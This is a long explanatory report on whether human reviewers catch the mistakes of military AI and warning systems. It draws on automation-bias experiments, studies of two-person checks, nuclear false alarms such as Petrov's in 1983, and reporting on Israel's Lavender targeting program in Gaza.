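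The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is reasonable to trust a better-tested adviser more, but the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. An armed force that oversold a system to its own officers could therefore make them more likely to accept the system's mistakes.

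### Distrusting or ignoring the machine

The largest experiment with military participants suggests the opposite. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting. Its abstract, reproduced in security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

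The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether decision-makers would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable. Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar and one of the project's three researchers, summarised the findings in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, and the team found no evidence of automation bias.

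This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's advice to a colleague's, but weaker evidence that they would catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose officers approve 90% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 75% of those that an AI proposes, whether or not the targets are genuine. They are averse to AI by this measure, yet they still approve three out of four wrong AI targets. Measuring how well a confirmation step works requires separate approval rates for right and wrong targets.

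Shereshevsky calls it "a single study with clear limitations". He also complains, fairly, that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without testing it, that officers will rubber-stamp AI advice.

Australian researchers tested a simpler kind of AI, which labels objects in a video. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked trainee officers to act as gunners covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which someone appeared holding a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. The participant could shoot by clicking a mouse or let the clip run out. Some clips had a correct label, some an incorrect one and some none.

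In the first round, with 54 participants, the labels had no statistically significant effect. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 participants. The labels still had no significant effect on decisions, although more participants said that correct labels had helped them and incorrect ones had hurt.

The blurred round produced only about 54 decisions for each type of label in each scene, so it could easily have missed an important effect, such as a difference of 15 percentage points. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an article from the same project by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, warns against extending the findings to real battlefields.

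More worryingly, participants made many mistakes that had little to do with AI. In one scene, some clips showed a person with a rifle and others a person with an oddly shaped camera. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision with clear footage was about 94% for the rifle and 32% for the camera, so participants usually shot the person with the camera. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of participants as hesitant to fire. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but they had no significant benefit in the model. Ignoring a machine's advice isn't safe if the person's own judgement is poor.

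### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues counted changes of mind after a disagreement, while Kahn and colleagues counted switches to a wrong answer among all trials with AI advice. The Israeli team compared approval rates for intelligence from AI and from human analysts, and the Australian team tested whether labels changed the share of correct decisions. The same group of soldiers could trust AI less than human analysts and still often defer to it when unsure.

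The tasks also gave people very different chances to check. The three experiments with a known share of wrong advice compare as follows.

| Study | What the person could check | Time limit | How often the AI was right | Judgements per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Only a memory of a photograph shown for 0.65 seconds | None for the decision | Half the time | 12 |
| Kahn and colleagues | The aircraft against a guide to its features | 10 or 7 seconds to classify | About half the time | 10 |
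| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | The person and the object in the video | The clip, about 20 seconds | Half of the labels | 12 |

Deference falls from the top of the table to the bottom. People deferred most when they had nothing to check the advice against, and hardly at all when they could watch the scene for themselves. The same pattern appeared within Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, where participants who kept their answers after a disagreement had initially been about 66% confident, while those who gave in had been about 50% confident. These results support the view that real control requires independent information, but three studies that differ in so many other ways can't prove it.

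Expertise probably matters too, since the most deferential participants were civilians and the others were mostly soldiers or cadets. But only Kahn and colleagues gave civilians and military participants the same task. Training can also make people more deferential. The Patriot crews of 2003 were professionals trained to trust the system.

Although their main findings differ, both studies suggest that people resist a machine's advice more when following it could kill civilians. In both of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. The Israeli personnel were most averse to AI when a strike would cause high collateral damage. This is encouraging for planned strikes, where the reviewer knows that people will die, but less reassuring for missile defence, where a crew that mistakes a jet for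 a missile doesn't think anyone is aboard.

The timing of the advice may also have made participants perform better than people would in practice. Holbrook and colleagues and Kahn and colleagues had participants commit to an answer before they saw the machine's. In an ordinary confirmation step, the machine proposes a target first and the person responds. A reviewer who has not formed an independent view has no earlier answer to defend, and researchers can't measure whether the advice changed the reviewer's mind. In the Australian experiment, the labels appeared on the video, which is closer to how such software works, but participants could see most of what they needed without them.

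All three experiments also tested only the active form of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the passive form, a failure to act when no alert comes. This omission is serious because many of the shootdown crews misread a missing signal. An experiment could test the passive form by occasionally switching off the signal that identifies an aircraft as friendly and recording whether participants look for other evidence.

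### Whether hurry makes people more deferential

None of these experiments isolates the effect of time pressure. Kahn and colleagues describe the 10- or 7-second limit as part of classifying the aircraft, and mention no limit on the later decision to accept or reject the advice. Their results therefore show how people treat advice after a hurried first look, rather than how well they check it under time pressure. Some of the Australian cadets complained that the clips were too slow, and the researchers thought more urgency might have made the labels more influential.

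Studies of other tasks have had mixed results. Rice and colleagues (2008), in *Automation Dependency and Performance Gains Under Time Pressure*, found that people searching for targets relied more on an automated aid when they were hurried. They performed better as a result, because following a good aid makes sense when there is no time to look.

Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found no such gain. Their participants searched X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. When the aid gave its advice before the person inspected the image, time pressure worsened performance, as it did for people working without an aid. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure did not measurably worsen performance. But the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

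Wrong AI advice can also mislead specialists. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The AI improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases its wrong advice overturned an initially correct assessment. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it did seem to make the mistakes worse, because hurried experts relied more on the wrong advice.

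Hurry generally makes people less accurate, but it doesn't always make them defer more to the machine. Even when deferring improves accuracy, it weakens the confirmation step as a safeguard. Suppose a hurried officer working alone would be right 65% of the time and the machine is right 90% of the time. The officer would be right most often by always following the machine, but would then catch none of its mistakes. An armed force that judges reviewers by average accuracy would therefore reward them for not checking. The confirmation step is only worth having if reviewers can catch some of the machine's errors, so commanders should measure how well they do that.

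The luggage experiment also suggests that people would do better if they inspected the evidence before seeing the machine's recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues similarly propose requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only to people who ask for it. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance, though its participants were planning healthy meals. Inspecting the evidence first is practical for a planned strike, where the reviewer can spend a minute on the imagery, but not for a ship's crew with 4 seconds to decide.

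### What explanations can and can't fix

An AI system can also show why it recommends a target. In the Israeli study, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and encouraged what the abstract calls "more thoughtful evaluations" of the advice. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information removed the gap in how participants treated intelligence from AI and from humans.

An explanation that makes officers trust a system more is useful if they are rejecting good advice, but it can also make them trust the system's mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed targets are wrong, and officers without explanations approve 70 of the 90 right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they approve 85 right ones and 7 wrong ones. The officers are less averse to the software and accept more of its good advice, but two more wrong strikes go ahead. If the explanations had exposed the errors, officers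 would have approved fewer wrong targets. The overall approval rate is a poor way to tell these outcomes apart because it can rise in both.

Civilian research suggests that whether explanations keep people from accepting an AI's wrong answers depends on how easy the explanations are to check. Earlier studies had often found that explanations did nothing to stop this. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that explanations helped people working through mazes with a simulated AI when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the review, the most effective designs push people to verify the output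 independently.

For targeting, this means that the content of an explanation matters more than its presence. An officer who is told only that a man matches the profile of a fighter with 92% confidence has nothing to verify. Showing the officer the intercepted call behind the match, with its date and a translation, provides evidence to judge. But the software selected that evidence and may have left out a call showing that the man is a baker, so an explanation cannot replace a source that the system did not choose.

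### Hours of approving a system that is usually right

Critics worry most about a long shift in which an officer approves one target after another from a system that is nearly always right. None of these experiments reproduces these conditions. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session took about 20, including a questionnaire. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that battlefield situations can last for hours and that their participants had no chance to get tired.

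The experimental AI was also far less reliable than any system an armed force would knowingly use. There is a practical reason for making it wrong half the time. If an AI is right 95% of the time, more than half the participants in a 12-trial experiment will never see it make a mistake, and researchers will learn little about how people handle one. But people who see frequent mistakes will behave differently from people who have seen none all week. Many of the Australian participants said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first error, which was reasonable when half the labels were wrong.

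A highly reliable system probably makes people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Bainbridge's evidence on the limits of attention and the history of the Patriot crews also suggest this. The short experiments may therefore underestimate how much officers would defer after months of routine use, although nobody has measured this for targeting.

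Regularly learning that approved targets were wrong could slow the drift by giving reviewers a reason to look harder, while a lack of feedback could speed it up if reviewers take the silence as proof that the system works. After an air strike, it may take weeks to learn who was in a building, if anyone ever does, and the person who approved the target may not find out. Holbrook and colleagues withheld feedback to imitate such decisions, but with only 12 trials they could not show how trust changes over time.

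Armed forces could run a better test by putting known false targets into the queue during exercises and publishing the share that officers catch. Airport-security agencies already do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice. At three minutes per target, an officer reviews 160 in an eight-hour shift. If the AI were 95% accurate, about eight of those would be wrong. Fifty officers working one shift each would see about 400 wrong targets, enough to compare the share they catch in the first hour with the share they catch in the last.

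Such a test would also need to include realistic pressure from superiors. Volunteers in these experiments worked alone and lost nothing by refusing a strike. Kahn and colleagues warn that military procedures might require personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, and they suggest studying this through experiments with whole teams. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds, as one source in Gaza described, may not particularly trust the machine but may be under orders to keep up.

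## Whether a second checker helps: laboratory tests and nuclear records

The volunteers in the targeting experiments decided alone. Armed forces often add a second person, assuming that two people will catch more of a machine's mistakes than one. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1990s with simulated aircraft, chemical plants and factory inspections. A second person usually helped much less than would be expected if the two checked independently. Nuclear forces have relied on pairs for about 60 years, with mixed results.

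### One pilot or two

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, starts with people working alone. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

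The missed events are the passive form of automation bias, which the recent targeting experiments did not measure. The effect was large even though the students underestimated the aid's reliability. Overall, the aid still raised correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

A further experiment used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems. Both knew they shared responsibility for monitoring. Across all crews, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure.

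If partners had missed events independently, an overall average of 1.85 misses would have meant about 2.6 for individuals and 1.1 for pairs. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected a gap that large, though a small benefit could have escaped notice. The co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, so a partner with no other task might have helped more. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) reports the crew experiment. A study of aircrews that Mosier led a year later also found no obvious advantage for teams.

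Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages made no difference, and neither did telling crews that they must check every instruction. Crews who learned beforehand about the typical mistakes people make with such aids followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid did not announce.

Skitka then told 70 students how reliable a computer and a set of gauges were, and asked them to choose between the two when they disagreed about which engine had failed. The students generally picked the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people in the simulator had obeyed wrong instructions because they never looked at the gauges. A second person can fix that only if someone checks the gauges, and having a partner apparently didn't make people check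 often enough.

### Less effort when somebody else is checking

Diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less responsible for a task when others share it. Psychologists call the resulting drop in effort social loafing, and Sagan feared this among guards at nuclear sites. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

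Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured how often people check a machine when someone else is also responsible. Thirty-six people supervised a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes while doing two other tasks. The plant's automation made 144 diagnoses, and fully checking each one required clicking on two readings. Some participants worked alone. Others believed they shared the checking with a partner behind a partition and that only the team's result would count. The automation never made a mistake, which gave all participants a reason to check less.

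| Who checked | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| One person sharing the task | 85 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125 | 87% |
| Two people who each check as often as a person alone, independently (calculated) | 137 | 95% |

The difference between 112 and 125 was not statistically significant, but the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The partners did not tend to skip the same diagnoses. If each had checked 85 independently of the other, together they would have covered about 119, slightly fewer than their actual 125. Pairs therefore fell short because each person checked less, which is a different problem from shared error and needs a different remedy.

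Telling people to expect feedback on their own performance made a second checker more useful in two later laboratory experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018). Participants who shared the task without expecting individual feedback found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. Those who expected it performed much like people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. An armed force could imitate this by recording and grading each officer's check separately before the two compare answers.

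A general sense of accountability may be harder to create. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits feel accountable, but this had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but perhaps conscientious people are more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully. Some pilots also remembered seeing signals that they had expected but that never appeared, much as the Vincennes crew remembered a descending aircraft.

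Loafing can also occur without visible signs. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports an experiment in which 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot made no mistakes for the first three quarters of the session, then missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five, and those following the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups examined about the same area of each board, took about the same time and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students following the robot looked without fully taking in what they saw.

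A minimum review time for targets would not detect this kind of failure, because the inattentive reviewers took as long as the attentive ones. Although the students had become worse at checking the robot, the robot and student together identified about 98% of all defects if the students kept the robot's correct marks, compared with 80% for students alone.

### Recent tests with AI as a partner

Research from 2025 and 2026 extended this work to human-AI teams but did not repeat the flight-crew experiment. People sometimes feel more responsible when they work with an AI than with a person. In one of four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 participants did a bank-loan task involving discrimination. They rated their own responsibility at about 48 out of 100 when they worked with an AI and 41 when they worked with a person. *Idle Minds* (Elshan, De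 Vreede and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI teammate's effect on loafing varied with how people perceived the AI's presence and how confident they were in their own knowledge. Neither result establishes that people check an AI more carefully, and the students who missed the robot's errors also felt responsible.

Breast-cancer screening provides a more direct test, because two specialists commonly read each scan. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review scans after a first reading by either another radiologist or an AI. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high if the AI had made the error. Telling the radiologists whether a colleague or the AI had read the scan first also led them to correct more errors. This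 is encouraging evidence that experts can stay sceptical of a machine, though the AI's maker was among the institutions behind the study. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, because it raised more false alarms.

The second readers also introduced errors. Across 1,760 double readings, they caught 20 of the 52 cancers that first readers had missed but dismissed 13 that first readers had found, so the number missed fell only from 52 to 45. The second readers also cancelled 193 of 394 false alarms and added 55 new ones. If both officers must approve a strike, the second officer cannot add a wrong strike but can still block a justified one.

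*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a scheme in which nobody sees anyone else's answer. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. The paper recombined about 41,000 human judgements from earlier studies, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. The scheme was right 4.45 percentage points more often than one person given the AI's advice.

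But the scheme was worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who had made their own judgement and then received wrong advice rejected it 80% of the time. The tie-breakers had not seen the AI's answer, so they were not deferring to it. The cases the AI got wrong were apparently hard for people too.

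The scheme helped on average because the AI was right 77% of the time and tie-breakers often supported it when it was. For planned strikes, commanders could keep the separate judgements and drop the tie-breaker, so that any disagreement stops the attack until someone finds new evidence. That would prevent some justified strikes, but a second person's guess would no longer decide whether a building is treated as a house or a headquarters. The rule would still fail when the person and the AI make the same mistake. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* describes the same limit for eye scans.

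### One check with two signatures

Hospitals require two nurses to check many high-risk medicines, so researchers can observe two-person checks in ordinary use. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses do or don't carry out these checks. It cites a study in which nurses performed more than 90% of the required double checks but did only about 1% fully independently. Most checks were "primed", meaning the first nurse had already told the second what to expect, and these brought no significant benefit.

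The nurses often had sensible reasons. They were short of time, a colleague was not always free, and the same patient had received the same dose for days. "It was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", one nurse told researchers. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes the second check they watched as "performative at best", something staff did mainly because the form needed two signatures.

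Two officers at one screen can make the same error. Suppose a radar operator announces that an aircraft is hostile and descending, and then asks a colleague to confirm it. The colleague sees the same data, including any fault in it, and now looks for signs of a descent instead of asking what the aircraft is doing. If the operator is senior, the colleague may also hesitate to disagree, as junior nurses sometimes do. It would be better for the colleague to read the altitude, preferably from another radar, and write it down before hearing the operator's view.

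### Two keys and a coded lock

Nuclear forces adopted the two-person rule mainly to stop one person from tampering with a weapon or using it without authority. The US military's version requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or certain critical parts. Each must be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures", so a guard who doesn't understand the work doesn't count. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers check that a launch order is genuine and then turn separate keys in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another centre normally has to do the same.

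These arrangements protect very well against one rogue officer, who would need accomplices, but they offer almost no protection against a false alarm. The officers can verify that an order is genuine but not that the attack that prompted it is real, so if a president gave the order because of a computer fault, two careful officers would both turn their keys.

A coded lock guards against everyone at a site cooperating to misuse a weapon, or someone seizing it. American engineers call it a permissive action link, a device in the weapon that prevents arming until someone enters a code, which higher authorities keep until they decide to release the weapon. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very little American supervision. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962. The lock separates those who hold the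 weapon from those who can authorise its use, and it keeps working if the crew are tired or disloyal.

A coded lock works only while the code is secret. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later campaigned for nuclear safety, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for enabling Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. By Blair's account, the setting lasted until 1977, and the crew's checklist told them to make sure that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, but it has not published enough of its records to settle the matter.

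If Blair was right, two officers were double-checking that a lock was open. The keys and the coded launch orders would still have been in place, so one person could not have launched a missile. But political leaders would have wrongly believed that the lock was an additional barrier.

### Alarms that independent information stopped

Missile-warning officers look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, while radars on the ground detect the missile or its warheads in flight. Sunlight that causes a false alarm on an infrared satellite should not also produce a radar echo. Radar confirmation takes longer because a ground radar cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon, minutes after launch.

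On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike, as did screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Their agreement did not confirm an attack, because they were all receiving the same output from NORAD's computers, into which someone had mistakenly fed a training scenario. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none had detected a launch. The alarm lasted about six minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard.

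The following June, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused two more alarms within four days. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other headquarters in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between headquarters, and the sensors again showed no attack. NORAD later changed the test messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings.

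Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote in a memoir that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call in the night about 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski was about to wake Carter when he learned in another call that the other warning systems showed nothing. Accounts differ on which of these alarms prompted the first call.

In these cases the second source helped because it did not pass through the broken equipment. A second officer looking at the same NORAD screen in 1979 would have confirmed the false attack. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that the warning system had produced 147 alarms in 18 months that had to be evaluated as possible attacks. Officers resolved all of them without a launch, which is much better evidence that checking works than a single famous case. But officers expect alarms to be false in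 peacetime. During a war, the same officers might have believed the same screens, as the Tor operator near Tehran believed his when a message went unanswered.

### Petrov's judgement

The Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov had less information to work with. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at the command centre for a new system of warning satellites when its computer reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov reported it as a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

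Ground radars showed no missiles, but it was too early for them to detect any. Petrov relied mostly on general knowledge, reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that the new system was not yet trustworthy. He later put the chance of a real attack at about fifty-fifty.

The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* says that Petrov narrowly averted a nuclear launch by using information that the computer did not have. Its description of his reasoning fits, but its claim about how close war came is less certain. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would have waited for further evidence before launching. Many details of the episode also come from interviews that Petrov gave years later.

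Petrov's decision supports giving people independent knowledge and the freedom to use it, rather than requiring a second signature. Petrov believed colleagues with purely military training would have passed the warning on. If the rules had required one of them to agree before anyone could dismiss the alarm, the extra check might have made things worse. A two-person check is safest when both people must agree to use force and either can stop it alone.

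### Six warheads that nobody noticed

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The missiles were going to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement and should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear warheads.

Several people should have noticed the nuclear warheads. The crews who took the missiles out of storage, moved them and loaded them did not properly check what was inside. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which had no nuclear warheads, and signed for all 12. The aircraft stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale in Louisiana and stood there for hours more. Airmen who came to unload it spotted the warheads about 36 hours after the weapons had left storage.

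The checks at Minot were far from independent. Each crew could assume that the one before had done its job, and the paperwork listed the missiles as harmless. The Air Force's own investigators blamed an erosion of standards at the two bases, so the missed checks came more from habit than from bad luck. More signatures of the same kind would not have helped, but one person inspecting all 12 missiles with a torch could have stopped the flight.

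The strictest safeguards also applied only to weapons known to be nuclear. Since everyone believed the missiles carried dummy warheads, nobody called for special guards or two-person control once the missiles had left storage. A targeting system has the same weakness if officers must take extra care only with targets that the software labels as risky. If the software wrongly labels a crowded building as empty, officers do not have to make the extra check that might have caught the mistake.

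### What a record without a detonation can prove

Defenders of nuclear procedures can reasonably reply that, despite what happened at Minot, there has never been a known unauthorised nuclear detonation. Several countries have kept thousands of weapons for decades, handled by a great many people, and nobody could have hidden an explosion. The chance that any particular weapon will detonate without authority in a given year must therefore be extremely low.

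The record is weaker evidence about the whole arsenal. The two-person rule and coded locks have been in use for roughly 65 years. If the yearly risk of an unauthorised detonation somewhere in the world were 1%, there would be about an even chance of having none in that time. Even at 4.5% a year, the chance of having none would be about 1 in 20. The clean record alone can't rule out either of these alarming risks.

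The nuclear record also can't show which safeguard is responsible. Armed forces also screen the people who work with nuclear weapons, guard the sites and build weapons that resist going off in a crash or fire. Perhaps almost nobody has ever tried to misuse a nuclear weapon. To judge the two-person rule by itself, researchers would need to know how often someone attempted an unauthorised act and how often a partner stopped it, but governments keep most of that secret.

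The nuclear record also does not transfer easily to ordinary targeting. Nuclear crews handle a small number of objects under rules that put control ahead of speed, whereas officers reviewing computer-generated targets may face dozens in a shift. Nuclear checks are also meant to prevent unauthorised use, while the usual worry with AI advice is an authorised strike on the wrong target.

### Promises to keep launch decisions human

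Governments have made clearer promises about nuclear launch than about most other uses of AI. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use them. Amoroso and colleagues describe the major nuclear powers in 2026 as apparently converging on this position. They add that these powers have not ruled out using AI to identify missile launches, detect launch preparations or help choose a response.

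The American-Chinese statement would allow a president to make the final decision personally while relying entirely on a mistaken AI warning, much as the task force commander approved the Vincennes's shot at an aircraft wrongly identified as an F-14. The 2022 wording is better because it also covers the information that reaches the decision-maker, although it does not say what the humans must be able to check.

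International law does not clearly settle whether a state may defend itself by force when it honestly but wrongly believes that it is under attack. Amoroso and colleagues note that lawyers have hardly explored this question and that the existing debate mostly concerns cyberattacks.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest a more specific promise, that no AI system will be the only way warnings reach a leader. If one program combined satellite and radar data into a single assessment, an error in the program could look like an attack confirmed by both sources. Officers would still need the separate readings and a direct line to the stations that produced them.

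## Reports on target approval in Gaza and Iran

Officers have to hurry through the targets for an air campaign mostly because their commanders want more targets. Journalists have described this kind of pressure in the Gaza war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and critics suspect it in the American and Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Officials in both wars have said that people, not software, make the decisions. The dispute is over what those people check and how much others have decided before they review a target.

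### Twenty seconds to hear a man's voice

Lavender is an Israeli program that rates how likely each resident of Gaza is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham (2024) revealed the program in *‘Lavender’*, an April investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers, who had all served in the war and used AI to generate targets, described the program anonymously.

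By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known fighters, searched for them among most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then let officers act on the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

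For junior suspects, officers still had to check that the target was male, on the assumption that the armed wings have no women in their ranks. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said it doesn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human". This check covered only the target's identity. Permission to bomb also depended on an estimate of how many civilians would die.

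A voice check can catch a mistake only when the person marked is a woman, such as a Hamas member's wife using his phone. B. said most of Lavender's errors arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. An officer who heard one of these men would approve the target. Suppose 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrong, as a 10% error rate implies, and a quarter of those were women. Perfect voice checks would remove 925 names and leave 2,775 wrongly marked men, so the error rate would fall only to about 7.7%. These figures count people marked, not people killed, and no public record establishes how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked.

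If the sample was 300 names, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%, rather than exactly 10%. The checkers' definition of a correct result matters more. They tested for affiliation with Hamas, which one source called "a vague boundary". Another source said the training data included civil defence workers.

Some of the officers defended the method. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and another officer thought verifying a junior suspect wasn't worth the time in wartime. B. may be right that grieving soldiers judge badly, but that is a reason to have someone calmer check the machine's output rather than to skip the check.

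### The denial and the evidence against part of it

The Guardian published the same story, but it had received the testimony of the same six officers (*'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, Magzter), so its report is not a second source.

In its reply to the Guardian, Israel's military (the IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF's directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm.

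The denial that the army predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with what one of its officers said the year before. In a private lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, adding that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology.

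Human Rights Watch also describes a weakness of positive-unlabelled learning, the method the program uses. The program is trained on examples of suspected militants and a much larger unlabelled population. Without confirmed examples of civilians, it may not reliably distinguish a fighter from a civil defence worker with similar phone habits. Changing phones or addresses often may raise a person's rating, although people in a war zone do both for ordinary reasons. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used these tools, or what other intelligence the officers combined with them, so its analysis is good evidence of the method's flaws but does not show how often officers caught them.

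### Seconds for some targets, hours for others

The Washington Post published a longer investigation in December 2024, Dwoskin's *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024). The version in the NZ Herald, which draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, confirms some of Abraham's account and complicates the rest. It covers both Lavender and the Gospel, a program that proposes buildings and other sites as targets.

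| Question | Abraham's sources | Dwoskin's sources | IDF's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did vetting take? | About 20 seconds to check a junior suspect's identity | From three minutes to five hours | Gives no times |
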